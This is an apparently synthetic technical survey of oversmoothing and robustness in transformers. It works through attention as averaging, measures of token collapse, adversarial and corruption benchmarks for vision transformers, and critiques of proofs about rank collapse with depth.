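# Smoothing, information loss and robustness in transformer representations

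## What smoothing and robustness mean in a transformer

A transformer is a neural network that represents its input as a list of vectors and updates them layer by layer. Each vector stands for one token, which is a word or part of a word in a language model, or a square patch of the picture in an image model (a vision transformer). Tokens exchange information through attention, which replaces each token's vector with a weighted average of all the tokens' vectors. Averages vary less than the values being averaged, so a deep stack of attention layers can make the token vectors of one input increasingly similar and, in the extreme case, indistinguishable. Researchers call this oversmoothing.

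Robustness, as distinct from smoothing, concerns how a model's answers change when the input changes in a way that should not matter, such as camera noise, fog, a lost word, or tiny pixel changes computed by an attacker to cause a mistake. Researchers have often linked the two, but they disagree about whether smoothing increases or reduces robustness.

### The parts of a layer

Abdullaev and Nguyen (2025), in *Transformer Meets Twicing*, run many of their tests on DeiT-Tiny, a small image classifier with 12 layers that makes a convenient example. The model cuts a picture of 224 by 224 pixels into 196 patches of 16 by 16. Each patch holds 768 numbers, one for each pixel in each of three colours. A learned linear map turns these into a vector of 192 numbers, and the model adds a code for the patch's position. The vectors form a matrix $X$ with $n = 196$ rows, one per patch, and $d = 192$ columns.

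An attention head multiplies every token vector by three learned matrices, $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$, to get a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$ for token $i$. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key measures how well the two match. The softmax function then exponentiates the scores in each row and divides them by their sum:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d_k})}$$

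Here $d_k$ is the number of entries in a query vector. The entries of the attention matrix $A$ are positive and each row sums to one, so the head's output for token $i$, $\sum_j A_{ij} v_j$, is a weighted average of the values. Language models that generate text from left to right apply a mask, which sets the weight of every later token to zero. A layer runs several heads in parallel, each with its own matrices, and another learned matrix combines their outputs.

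The remaining parts fit into two lines, which Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *Anti-Oversmoothing in Deep Vision Transformers via the Fourier Domain Analysis*, write for a vision transformer as

$$X' = X + \mathrm{MSA}(\mathrm{LayerNorm}(X)), \qquad Y = X' + \mathrm{FFN}(\mathrm{LayerNorm}(X'))$$

MSA is the attention step with all its heads. The "$X\,+$" is the residual connection: the layer adds its result to its input instead of replacing it. FFN, the feed-forward part, is a small network that processes each token separately and so cannot mix tokens. Layer normalisation also works inside a single token: it subtracts the mean of that token's own coordinates, divides by their standard deviation and applies a learned scale and shift. (That mean has nothing to do with the mean over tokens, which matters below.)

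Transformers differ in where and how they normalise. *Setting the Record Straight on Transformer Oversmoothing* (Dovonon, Bronstein and Kusner, 2024) distinguishes models that normalise before attention, such as GPT and the original vision transformer, from models that normalise after the residual addition, such as BERT. The language-model layer in *Sink vs. diagonal patterns as mechanisms for attention switch and oversmoothing prevention* (Súkeník, Lampert and colleagues, 2026) uses RMSNorm, which rescales a vector without subtracting its mean.

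### Why averaging draws tokens together

Take two tokens, $(4, 0)$ and $(0, 4)$, and leave out everything except the attention matrix. Let each token put weight 0.75 on itself and 0.25 on the other. One round gives

$$0.75\,(4,0) + 0.25\,(0,4) = (3,1), \qquad 0.25\,(4,0) + 0.75\,(0,4) = (1,3)$$

A second round gives $(2.5, 1.5)$ and $(1.5, 2.5)$, and a third gives $(2.25, 1.75)$ and $(1.75, 2.25)$. The mean stays at $(2, 2)$ while the gap between the tokens halves each time.

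The spread across tokens cannot grow with any other choice of weights either, because in each coordinate a weighted average lies between the smallest and largest of the numbers averaged. Wang and colleagues proved that repeated multiplication by a softmax attention matrix eliminates the differences between tokens in the limit.

A real layer does more than multiply by $A$. With the residual connection added, one round of the example gives $(7, 1)$ and $(1, 7)$. The gap widens from 4 to 6 in each coordinate, but the mean doubles, so the tokens are still more alike relative to their mean than before. If the value matrix also flips the sign of every vector, the layer computes input minus average, which gives $(1, -1)$ and $(-1, 1)$. This removes the shared part and leaves only the difference. The claim that attention smooths is therefore about the matrix $A$. A whole layer's effect also depends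 on learned weights, which is the main point of Dovonon and colleagues.

### Three things that go by the name of detail

Much of this literature borrows its vocabulary from signal processing, and the borrowing causes confusion. Treat the list of tokens as a signal and take its Fourier transform along the list. The zero-frequency part is the mean over tokens, repeated in every row. The high-frequency component is everything else:

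$$\mathrm{HF}(X) = X - \tfrac{1}{n}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top X$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of $n$ ones. *Frequency-Aware Token Reduction for Efficient Vision Transformer* (2025) likewise treats the mean-centred matrix as a high-pass filtered version of $X$. "High" is a generous word for it, since every frequency above zero counts, however slow the variation. Shuffle the rows and the size of this component does not change at all. It measures **differences between tokens** and is blind to how they are arranged.

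**Pixel frequency** is how fast brightness or colour varies across the picture. It does not determine how much the token vectors differ. A photograph of a sky that fades from dark blue to white has almost no fine detail, but patches at opposite ends differ a lot. In wallpaper with a fine pattern that repeats every 16 pixels, the pixel frequency is high but every patch is identical, so the token vectors initially differ only because of their position codes.

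The wallpaper also shows how a fine texture can survive when token differences vanish. The map from patch to vector takes in all 768 pixel values at once, so the texture is already part of each token's vector before any attention happens, and averaging identical vectors returns the same vector. Even in an ordinary photograph, a texture present in many patches can leave a clear trace in their mean, though averaging loses the information about which patches had it. (The map from 768 numbers to 192 has to discard something, but that loss comes before attention and is not smoothing in the sense meant here.) Likewise, the fact that attention is a low-pass filter over tokens does not imply that it removes fine-grained noise inside the patches, which may pass straight through.

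**Sensitivity** is how much the output changes for a given small change in the input, so it compares two inputs, while the other two notions involve only one. Suppose a layer gives all $n$ tokens the plain mean of the values. The token differences are now zero, but a shift of $\delta$ in one value still moves every output by $\delta/n$, which is about half a percent of $\delta$ with 196 patches. If a layer instead does no mixing, the token differences stay intact, but a classifier that uses a single token has no sensitivity to the others. Súkeník and colleagues list low sensitivity to particular input tokens separately, as oversquashing.

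### Three measures of oversmoothing

Dovonon and colleagues sort earlier work by how it measures smoothing, and find three yardsticks in use.

The frequency ratio is the size of the high-frequency component divided by the size of the mean component. It is zero only when all token vectors are equal.

Token similarity is the average cosine of the angle between pairs of tokens. It equals 1 when all the tokens point the same way. Zhang and Papyan call it a standard metric in *Laplacian Heads Improve Transformers by Smoothing Token Representations* (2026).

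Effective rank estimates how many independent directions the tokens occupy. It equals $\exp(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i)$, where $p_i = \sigma_i / \sum_j \sigma_j$ and the singular values $\sigma_i$ of $X$ are the strengths of its independent directions. A value of 1 means that all tokens lie along one line through the origin, which is rank collapse. An ordinary rank count would depend heavily on the threshold below which a singular value counts as zero.

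For the two tokens of the averaging example the measures come out as follows.

| Rounds of averaging | Tokens | Frequency ratio | Token similarity | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (4, 0), (0, 4) | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | (3, 1), (1, 3) | 0.5 | 0.60 | 1.89 |
| 2 | (2.5, 1.5), (1.5, 2.5) | 0.25 | 0.88 | 1.65 |
| 3 | (2.25, 1.75), (1.75, 2.25) | 0.125 | 0.97 | 1.42 |

When the similarity between tokens is 0.97, the part that differs between them is still an eighth the size of the part they share, and the effective rank is well above 1. The similarity alone would suggest collapse, so figures from papers that use different measures are hard to compare.

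The frequency ratio is the strictest of the three measures. If it goes to zero, all tokens approach one common vector, so their angles close and their rank collapses too. Collapse in the other two measures doesn't imply a frequency ratio of zero. The tokens $(1,1)$ and $(3,3)$ have similarity 1 and effective rank 1, but a frequency ratio of 0.5 because they differ in length. The tokens $(2,2)$ and $(-1,-1)$ also have effective rank 1, but their similarity is $-1$ because they point in opposite directions. A proof of rank collapse is therefore weaker than it may sound, since a later layer can still distinguish such tokens easily.

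### Attacks, corruptions and scores

Most robustness tests in this field use ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and measure either worst-case or average-case accuracy. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) defines adversarial robustness as accuracy under the most damaging small change, tailored to the particular model, and corruption robustness as average accuracy over disturbances chosen without reference to the model.

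An attack's budget is the largest change it may make to any pixel value. With values from 0 to 255, a budget of 4/255 lets each value rise or fall by up to 4. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) computes how the model's loss, its error on the correct label, responds to each pixel, then uses the whole budget $\epsilon$ in one step: $x' = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L)$. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps, recomputing the gradient each time and bringing the picture back within the budget whenever a step exceeds it. Simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA) estimates the gradient from the model's outputs on randomly perturbed copies of the picture, so the attacker needs no access to the model's internals.

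Abdullaev and Nguyen use a perturbation budget of 4/255 for FGSM and 20-step PGD, and 1/255 for SPSA. Their unmodified DeiT-Tiny classifies 72.00% of clean images correctly, 29.88% under FGSM, 8.16% under PGD and 66.41% under SPSA. The drop under SPSA is small partly because its budget is a quarter of the others. *Elliptical Attention* (2024) uses a budget of 3/255 for attacks on the larger DeiT-Small, so raw scores are rarely comparable between papers.

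Retained accuracy is robust accuracy divided by clean accuracy. *Understanding The Robustness in Vision Transformers* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2022) introduces it as the "retention rate" for corrupted images. For the DeiT-Tiny just mentioned, it is 41% under FGSM, 11% under PGD and 92% under SPSA. The ratio corrects for models that do better on disturbed images only because they do better on all images, but it can make a poor model look good, so robust accuracy is needed too. For example, a model that falls from 50% to 45% retains 90% of its accuracy, while one that falls from 80% to 60% retains only 75% but is still right more often on disturbed images.

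The standard corruption test is ImageNet-C, by Hendrycks and Dietterich. It applies 15 kinds of noise, blur, weather and digital damage to ImageNet's validation pictures, each at five severities. For a corruption $c$, the model's error rates $E_{s,c}$ over the severities $s$ add up to a total, which one divides by the total for AlexNet, an early image network:

$$\mathrm{CE}_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}$$

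The mean over the 15 corruptions is the mean corruption error (mCE), in percent. Lower is better, and AlexNet scores 100. ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network (one built from small local filters, without attention), scores 76.7. A lower mCE can simply mean a better classifier, and ResNet-50's clean error is also far lower, at 23.9% against AlexNet's 43.5%. When Hendrycks and Dietterich subtracted the clean error from the numerator and denominator of the fraction, they found negligible change from AlexNet to the ResNets.

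Two other image sets, ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R, test how a model copes with unusual pictures and contain no added disturbance. In *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019), Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues present ImageNet-A, a set of 7,500 unmodified photographs in 200 classes that they kept because ResNet-50 got them wrong. For dragonflies, they started with 81,413 pictures and ended with 80. They estimate human accuracy at about 90%, while one convolutional network of the time scored around 2%. ImageNet-R contains paintings and other artistic renditions of ImageNet classes. Results on these two sets don't directly show how a model handles small changes to an input.

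For text, the usual test replaces random words with the string "AAA". Abdullaev and Nguyen replace 4% of the words and *Elliptical Attention* replaces 2.5%, both using models trained on clean text. Performance is measured by perplexity, which rises as the model assigns less probability to the words that actually follow. In Abdullaev and Nguyen's test, the perplexity of a standard small transformer rose from 37.51 to 55.17. Some of that rise comes from lost information that no architecture could recover, because each replacement deletes the original word.

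### Two opposed expectations

Arguments that smoothing helps and arguments that it hurts both start by treating attention as a denoiser. Zhou and colleagues model the input as a clean code plus Gaussian noise, and show that under mild assumptions self-attention is one step of a procedure that groups similar tokens and filters out the rest. If averaging removes most of a disturbance, smoothing should make the model more robust to it.

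Abdullaev and Nguyen also write the input as signal plus noise, and compare attention to non-local means, a filter that removes noise from photographs by averaging similar regions. They worry that applying the filter a dozen times suppresses useful signal along with the noise, leaving the model less information to tell inputs apart. Wang and colleagues similarly hold that smoothing reduces deep models' expressiveness, the range of distinctions they can represent. By this reasoning, a smoothed model should be easier to push into a wrong answer.

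Some papers take positions in between. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) treats growing similarity as a problem only once it destroys enough of the ability to discriminate, and Zhang and Papyan argue that some forms of smoothing are beneficial.

Evidence that smoothing makes a model's internal vectors move less is not enough to show that the model is more robust. An answer flips when a disturbance moves the scores by more than the margin, which is the chosen answer's lead over the runner-up, and smoothing may shrink the margin along with the movement. For example, halving every score a model produces halves its sensitivity and its Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of output change to input change, but leaves its answer to every input unchanged.

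## Proofs about depth: when attention erases the differences between tokens

If a transformer consists only of attention layers with one head each, the representations of an input's tokens tend to become identical as they pass through the stack. Researchers largely agree on this, but they disagree about how the outcome changes with residual connections, feed-forward layers and normalisation, which all transformers in practical use have.

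### Networks made only of attention

Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021), in *Attention is not all you need*, measure how far a set of tokens is from collapse by subtracting from every token the one vector that fits them all best. Call the size of what remains $r$. (They take the geometric mean of two matrix norms, the largest column sum and the largest row sum of absolute values.) For one head per layer they bound $r$ after a layer by the cube of $r$ before it:

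$$r_{\text{out}} \le c\, r_{\text{in}}^{3}, \qquad c = \frac{4\beta}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

Here $\beta$ is an upper bound on the product of the norms of the combined query-key matrix and the value matrix. Over $L$ layers the bound becomes $c^{(3^L-1)/2}\, r_0^{3^L}$. The exponent grows exponentially with depth, which is why the collapse is called "doubly exponential". With $H$ heads, $c$ is $H$ times larger.

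We can see where the cube comes from by writing each token as a common vector plus its own deviation. The score between two tokens then splits into four products. Two of them are the same for every key in a row, and softmax ignores anything added equally to a whole row. A third is the same in every row, so it gives all tokens the same weights. Only the product of the two deviations can make one token's weights differ from another's, and if the deviations are a tenth as large, that product is a hundredth as large. The layer then applies these slightly different weights to the deviations themselves, which adds the third factor of the cube. Attention therefore smooths faster as the tokens become more alike.

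With $u = \sqrt{c}\,r$, the rule becomes $u_{\text{out}} \le u_{\text{in}}^3$, which guarantees collapse only if $u$ starts below 1. From 0.9, the bound falls to 0.73, 0.39, 0.06 and 0.0002 in four layers, while from 2 it rises to 8 and then 512. The theorem therefore covers networks with small weights, or tokens that already resemble each other. Dong and colleagues saw collapse more widely in practice. They removed the residual connections from the language models BERT, ALBERT and XLNet and ran them on 32 excerpts of Wikipedia biographies. The token differences vanished quickly, both before and after training. They caution that removing these connections from a trained model gives its feed-forward parts inputs very unlike those in training.

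Wang and colleagues found gaps in the proof. One step replaces $e^x$ with the upper bound $1+2x$, which fails once $x$ exceeds about 1.26. They report that Dong's team confirmed a missing assumption in this step, that certain differences between scores are at most 1. Another step needs matrices without negative entries, and Dong's team suggested taking absolute values to meet this condition. Wang's team also gave a two-token counterexample to a third inequality, in which the side that should be smaller equals 4 and the other equals 3.

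The proof looks repairable. The inequality holds if one replaces the largest entry of a certain diagonal matrix with the sum of its entries, though the constant then grows with the number of tokens. The score differences also fall below 1 once the tokens are close enough. The cubic mechanism still works, but the printed constant is unreliable.

### Attention as a low-pass filter

Wang and colleagues prove collapse from much weaker assumptions, at the price of a slower rate. Their proof uses only the positive entries and unit row sums of the attention matrix $A$. Because of the row sums, $A$ leaves a list of equal numbers unchanged, so $A\mathbf{1} = \mathbf{1}$ and the list of ones is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 1. The Perron-Frobenius theorem, a classical result about positive matrices, adds that this eigenvalue occurs only once and that all others are smaller than 1 in absolute value.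 Under repeated multiplication the components that belong to the smaller eigenvalues die out:

$$A^t z \;\to\; \mathbf{1}\,(u^\top z)$$

Every token ends with the same number, a weighted average of the starting values with fixed weights $u$. This holds however the model computes its scores.

The matrix in the earlier two-token example, with 0.75 on the diagonal and 0.25 off it, has eigenvalues 1 and 0.5. The second eigenvalue determines how fast the gap shrinks, so the gap halved in each round. After twelve rounds, 0.02% of the difference remains if the second eigenvalue is 0.5, and 54% remains if it is 0.95. So the limit theorem alone doesn't imply that a 12-layer model smooths much.

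A real network also computes a new attention matrix in every layer. Wang's team extend the result to products of different attention matrices, since such a product also has positive entries and rows that sum to one. But they define a low-pass filter by repeating one operation forever, so the extension covers a fixed block of layers repeated endlessly, not an endless series of new matrices. In such a series, some difference between tokens can survive. For example, if two tokens exchange a weight of 1/4 in the first layer, 1/16 in the second, 1/64 in the third, and so on, all the weights are positive, yet the gap between the tokens never falls below about 42% of its original size.

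This escape requires scores that grow without limit. If no score exceeds $\alpha$ in absolute value, every weight is at least $e^{-2\alpha}/n$. Each layer's averaging then shrinks the range of values in every coordinate to at most $1 - e^{-2\alpha}$ of its former width. For $\alpha = 1$ that is 86% per layer and 17% after twelve, however the matrices change. (The value matrices, which can stretch the vectors again, are left out of this calculation.)

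### A rate, and how loose it is

To include the value matrix, Wang and colleagues bound how much of the high-frequency component gets through one head:

$$\|\mathrm{HF}(AXW_V)\| \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{n e^{2\alpha}}{e^{2\alpha}+n-1}}\;\|W_V\|\;\|\mathrm{HF}(X)\|$$

The norm of the value matrix $W_V$ is the most it can stretch any vector, and the square root is an upper bound on how much $A$ can stretch one. The proof derives this square root by bounding the largest weight a token can give to another, then using that to bound the column sums of $A$. For a vision transformer with 197 tokens (196 patches and one extra token that collects information for the classification), the bound guarantees shrinkage only if the norm of $W_V$ is below the figure in the last column.

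| Largest score $\alpha$ | Factor for $A$ | Norm of $W_V$ must be below |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 2.68 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 6.55 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 11.5 | 0.09 |
| no limit | 14.0 | 0.07 |

When every score is 0, all weights are equal and one round of averaging erases every difference. The true factor is then 0, while the bound gives 1.

The factor can exceed 1, even though averaging cannot widen the range of the values, because the size of the high-frequency component depends on the sum of squares over all tokens. Suppose one token out of a hundred has the value 1 and the others 0. If half the tokens then copy that one in a single attention step, the range stays the same but the size of the differences between tokens rises from about 1 to 5.

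### What the other parts do to the bound

With $H$ heads, Wang's team obtain a factor of $\sigma_1\sigma_2 H s$, where $\sigma_1$ is the largest norm among the value matrices, $\sigma_2$ is the largest norm among the matrices that combine the heads' outputs, and $s$ is the square root above. A residual connection around the attention step adds 1 to this factor. A feed-forward part multiplies the result by its Lipschitz constant $\sigma_3$. If that part also has a residual connection, $\sigma_3$ is 1 plus the Lipschitz constant of the part without the connection.

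With three heads, norms of 0.3 and $s = 2.68$, the factor is 0.72 without the residual connection, so the differences must shrink. With the residual connection, the factor is 1.72. An upper bound above one doesn't show whether the detail survives, since over twelve attention steps the differences could vanish, grow almost 700-fold or end up anywhere in between.

Wang and colleagues nevertheless conclude that dilution is inevitable. In their view, heads, residual connections and feed-forward parts cannot amplify the differences between tokens without amplifying the mean as well. Their inequalities do not prove this, and a small example with two heads contradicts it. For the earlier tokens $(4,0)$ and $(0,4)$, a head with weights 0.75 and 0.25 gives $(3,1)$ and $(1,3)$, and a head with equal weights gives $(2,2)$ for both. Each head's output is an average of the tokens, but the combining matrix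 can subtract the second output from the first, and the result need not be an average. The layer then returns $(1,-1)$ and $(-1,1)$, which removes the mean and leaves only the difference.

Something similar happens in graph networks, where each node repeatedly combines its vector with its neighbours'. *Towards Understanding and Avoiding Limitations of Convolutions on Graphs* (Roth, 2025) shows that a network with a single pattern of mixing amplifies the same components in all channels at every step, and that avoiding this requires several patterns. Roth attributes rank collapse to this effect combined with the growing dominance of one component over many steps, and treats oversmoothing as a special case.

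Dong and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion from Wang's team about residual connections, also on limited grounds. They rewrote the network as a sum over paths, each of which either passes through one head or skips attention in each layer. One path skips attention in every layer and leaves the input unchanged. They used this to show that infinitely many settings of the weights preserve the token differences at any depth. But their example set every value matrix to zero, so attention contributed nothing. They left open the problem of finding a useful lower bound for networks where attention does contribute.

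The path picture does suggest how such networks might still work, by relying on short paths. With 12 layers and three heads there are about 17 million paths, and fewer than one in 2,500 passes through three heads or fewer. Dong's team trained small models to memorise labels, sort letters and find the convex hull of a set of points, then tested groups of paths separately. Paths through a single head reached accuracies above 0.8, 0.6 and 0.65 on the three tasks, while long paths did little better than guessing. But the models had learned to use all paths together, so a long path that fails alone could still contribute to the sum.

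In Dong's bound, the Lipschitz constant of the feed-forward layers multiplies the constant $c$, so a network can slow the collapse by stretching its vectors more. Dong and colleagues point out that this stretching also makes a model less robust to perturbed inputs. They conjecture, but did not test, that models dominated by long paths are more fragile for this reason.

### The sign of the value matrix

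Norms ignore signs, so $W_V$ and $-W_V$ give identical bounds, although flipping the sign reversed the outcome in the earlier two-token example. Dovonon and colleagues build their reply on this point. They analyse a layer with a residual connection, one fixed attention matrix $A$ and one fixed product $H$ of the value and projection matrices (the projection matrix is the one that follows a head's weighted average). Repeating this layer multiplies each component of the token matrix by a factor

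$$1 + \lambda^{H}\lambda^{A}$$

per layer, where $\lambda^H$ is an eigenvalue of $H$ and $\lambda^A$ one of $A$. The part that all tokens share has $\lambda^A = 1$.

Suppose $A$ is symmetric with eigenvalues 1 and 0.2. If the value eigenvalue is $+0.5$, each layer multiplies the shared part by 1.5 and the differences by 1.1. If it is $-0.5$, each layer multiplies the shared part by 0.5 and the differences by 0.9.

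| Value eigenvalue | Shared part after 12 layers | Differences after 12 layers | Differences relative to shared part |
|---|---|---|---|
| $+0.5$ | × 130 | × 3.1 | × 0.024 |
| $-0.5$ | × 0.00024 | × 0.28 | × 1,150 |

With the positive eigenvalue, the differences triple in absolute size, but their growth factor is only about 2% of the shared part's. With the negative eigenvalue, they lose almost three quarters of their absolute size but grow about 1,150-fold relative to the shared part. Relative size usually matters more, because normalisation rescales each token as a whole. If the shared part dominates, a difference that is 2% of a token's length before rescaling is still about 2% afterwards.

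In the limit of infinite depth, the component with the largest factor dominates. Dovonon and colleagues show that if all eigenvalues of $H$ are positive, the tokens converge to a common vector, up to overall scale. If all lie between $-1$ and 0, the component with the smallest attention eigenvalue dominates and the tokens stay distinct. However, only one pattern of differences between them remains, so they lie along one line and the rank collapses, as it did for $(2,2)$ and $(-1,-1)$ above. Only ties between the largest factors can prevent this rank collapse. Without a residual connection, the factor is $\lambda^H\lambda^A$, the shared part always dominates, and all three measures of oversmoothing indicate collapse.

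The condition on the signs is strict. Suppose the attention eigenvalues are 1 and 0.2. A single value eigenvalue of $+0.1$ multiplies the shared part by 1.1, so the shared part eventually outgrows differences that an eigenvalue of $-0.5$ multiplies by 0.9. Large negative eigenvalues also let the shared part dominate. For example, $-3$ multiplies the shared part by $-2$ and the differences by only 0.4.

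This reply refutes the claim that oversmoothing is inevitable, but it does not describe a complete transformer. It assumes infinite depth, the same attention matrix and weights in every layer, and no normalisation or feed-forward part. Dovonon and colleagues state that normalisation and the feed-forward part break their method, and that they have no rates of convergence. They also assume that the eigenvalues of $A$ are real, but an attention matrix that isn't symmetric can have complex ones. They used measurements and retrained models to investigate whether the signs matter in trained models.

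### Networks before training

At the start of training the weights are random, so one can calculate what happens on average. In *Signal Propagation in Transformers*, Noci, Anagnostidis and colleagues (2022) assume that every token then attends equally to all others, and they replace the nonlinear function in the feed-forward part with a linear one. They prove that attention is equal when queries and keys have infinitely many entries, and their simulations with about 512 entries come close to the theory.

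Equal attention adds the same vector to every token. The differences stay as they were while the shared part grows, and if the layer multiplies the attention output by a strength $a$ before adding it, the expected squared length of the shared part grows by $1 + a^2$ per layer. The feed-forward part scales both alike. For 197 tokens that start with equal lengths and at right angles to each other, their formulas give an average correlation of

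$$\rho_L = \frac{(1+a^2)^L - 1}{(1+a^2)^L + 196}$$

With $a = 1$, this value is 0.24 after six layers and 0.95 after twelve, and it tends to 1 as depth increases. With $a = 1/\sqrt{L}$, the value is 0.008 after twelve layers and stays below 0.009 at any depth. So a residual connection alone doesn't prevent collapse in an untrained network, but a suitably scaled one does.

Dovonon and colleagues suspect that the assumption of equal attention explains the conflict with their own result, but it cannot be the whole explanation. Equal attention has eigenvalues 1 and 0, so under their fixed-weight rule a value eigenvalue of $-0.5$ would halve the shared part in each layer and leave the differences unchanged. The random weights matter more because each layer draws a new value matrix. What the layer adds therefore points in a direction unrelated to the shared part so far, and on average the squared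 lengths add, whatever the signs. Training can change this by giving the value matrices a consistent orientation.

Noci and colleagues treat collapse at this stage mainly as an obstacle to learning. If all tokens are equal, every choice of attention weights yields the same average, so small changes to the queries and keys have no effect and their gradients vanish. In a simplified setting, the expected squared gradient for the queries is proportional to $(1-\rho)^2$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between tokens. At a correlation of 0.95, it is 1/400 of its value for uncorrelated tokens. They trained a translation model with six encoder and six decoder layers using plain gradient descent. Replacing normalisation with scaled residual branches raised its BLEU score, which measures overlap with reference translations, from 31.36 to 32.79. Sharpening the softmax as well raised it to 35.69, slightly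 above the 35.39 of the standard model trained with the Adam optimiser.

*Transformers Get Stable* (2024) follows the signal through whole transformer blocks at initialisation and confirms that $1/\sqrt{L}$ scaling prevents collapse. Dropout, which sets random entries of the vectors to zero during training, also keeps the correlation between tokens below 1. But the differences it creates are random and carry no information about the input, so low token similarity does not prove that detail has survived.

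Collapse depends on the number of tokens as well as on depth. *Mind the Gap* (2024) traces collapse in untrained attention layers to the gap between the two largest eigenvalues of the attention matrix. This gap makes the token matrix lose rank as the number of tokens grows, even in a single layer, and it speeds up the collapse with depth. The paper proposes removing the direction of the largest eigenvalue, the same direction that Wang's theorem singles out, from every attention matrix.

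### Masks and normalisation

The theorems of Wang's and Dovonon's teams require strictly positive attention weights. The mask in language models that generate text sets some weights to zero, so neither theorem applies to them as it stands, but collapse can still happen. The first token attends only to itself, so it never moves if the model has only attention and the value matrix changes nothing. Suppose the first token is at $(4,0)$ and a second token starts at $(0,4)$. If the second token splits its weight evenly between the two, it moves towards the first, to $(2,2)$, then $(3,1)$, then $(3.5, 0.5)$.

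*On the Role of Attention Masks and LayerNorm in Transformers* (Wu, Ajorlou and colleagues, 2024) proves that masked attention on its own still collapses exponentially, and that sparse masks, or local masks that restrict each token to its neighbourhood, slow the collapse.

Wu and colleagues disagree with Dong's team about layer normalisation. Dong and colleagues had argued that it "plays no role", because it amounts to multiplying by a matrix, which cannot raise the token matrix's rank. This argument has two weaknesses. Their formula uses the mean and standard deviation of each column, taken across tokens, while layer normalisation computes both within a single token. Also, a token matrix that is collapsing usually still has full rank but is very small in some directions, so rescaling could strengthen those directions without raising the rank. Wu and colleagues find that with layer normalisation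 the collapse remains exponential for certain classes of value matrices, but that attention with normalisation is much more expressive than researchers had assumed. The value matrix determines the outcome, as it does in Dovonon's analysis.

The position of normalisation also affects how quickly tokens become alike. In simulations by Noci and colleagues, normalising before attention slowed the rise in correlation when the branches were unscaled, but made little difference once they were scaled. *Transforming Rank* (Everett, 2026) explains a related pattern in stacks of feed-forward blocks at initialisation. It studies the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the output with respect to the input, whose effective rank estimates how many independent directions of change in the input still affect the output. Each block loses some of that rank, and the residual connection restores part of it.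 When normalisation follows the residual addition, the block's contribution stays equally strong relative to the residual connection at every depth, and the rank collapses. When normalisation comes at the start of the block, the relative contribution fades with depth and the rank levels off.

Keeping the rank high has a drawback in her account. If the residual connections carry almost everything, the network behaves like a collection of shallow networks and its layers no longer build on each other, much as in Dong's description of short paths. Her blocks contain no attention, so this rank loss adds to any smoothing between tokens.

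None of these results covers a complete trained transformer whose attention changes from layer to layer.

| Source | Network and assumptions | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues | Attention only; small weights or similar tokens; proof needs repair | Doubly exponential collapse |
| Dong and colleagues | Attention with residual connections | Some weights preserve all differences, for example value matrices of zero |
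| Wang and colleagues | One attention matrix, or a fixed product of several, repeated forever | Only a common value survives |
| Wang and colleagues | One layer with bounded scores | Upper bound on differences; shrinkage guaranteed only if the factor is below 1 |
| Dovonon and colleagues | Residual connection; same attention and weights in all layers; infinite depth; no normalisation or feed-forward part | Outcome depends on the eigenvalues of the value-projection matrix |
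| Noci and colleagues | Random weights; equal attention; linear feed-forward part | Correlation tends to 1 unless branches shrink as $1/\sqrt{L}$ |
| *Transformers Get Stable* | Whole blocks with random weights | Dropout or branch scaling prevents collapse |
| *Mind the Gap* | Attention layers with random weights | Collapse with the number of tokens, which speeds collapse with depth |
| Wu and colleagues | Masked attention only | Exponential collapse, slower with sparse or local masks |
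| Wu and colleagues | Attention with layer normalisation | Exponential collapse for certain classes of value matrices |
| Everett | Feed-forward blocks with random weights; no attention | Jacobian rank collapses with normalisation after the residual addition, levels off with normalisation before the block |

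## Proofs about sensitivity: what averaging does to a disturbed input

The proofs about depth concern a single input passing through a network, whereas robustness depends on how far apart the outputs are for an original input and a disturbed copy. If the attention weights stay fixed, simple arithmetic gives this distance and shows why smoothing can help one classifier and harm another. In a real transformer, the disturbance also changes the weights, and this change can amplify the disturbance.

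### Four tokens through six layers

Suppose four tokens hold the numbers 1, 3, 5 and 7, and each layer halves every token's distance from their mean of 4. (An attention matrix with 0.625 on the diagonal and 0.125 everywhere else does this.) After six layers the distances are 1/64 of their original size, so the tokens hold about 3.95, 3.98, 4.02 and 4.05, and neighbours differ by about 0.031 instead of 2.

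If we add 0.4 to the first token at the start, the mean rises by 0.1, and averaging preserves this increase. The other 0.3 is a deviation from the mean, and after six layers it shrinks to 0.005. The first token is then 0.105 higher than it would have been, and the others are 0.098 higher. If we add 0.4 to every token instead, only the mean changes, and all four tokens end up 0.4 higher.

So averaging weakens a local disturbance by spreading it out, but doesn't change one that all tokens share. Noise that is independent across tokens lies in between. Averaging four tokens halves its standard deviation, and averaging 196 patches divides it by 14.

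Whether this makes a classifier steadier depends on how it uses the tokens. The mean moves by 0.1 with or without the six layers, so they don't help a classifier that averages all tokens at the end. A classifier that uses only the first token gains some protection, because its input moves by 0.105 instead of 0.4, but changes in the other three tokens now affect it too.

Smoothing also doesn't help a classifier that uses the difference between the first two tokens. The disturbance reduces that difference from 2 to 1.6 before smoothing and from 0.031 to 0.025 afterwards, a loss of 20% in both cases. Smoothing hurts the classifier if something later adds noise, such as rounding in low-precision arithmetic. An error of 0.01 is 0.5% of the original difference but 32% of the smoothed one.

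### Sensitivity to a token equals its stationary weight

All four tokens count equally here because the attention matrix treats them alike. For any other fixed matrix $A$, the common value in Wang's theorem is a weighted mean $u^\top z$ of the starting values $z$. The weights $u$, called the stationary distribution of $A$, sum to one and satisfy $u^\top A = u^\top$. Since the limit is linear in $z$, changing token $j$'s starting value by $\delta$ shifts every token's limit by exactly $u_j\delta$.

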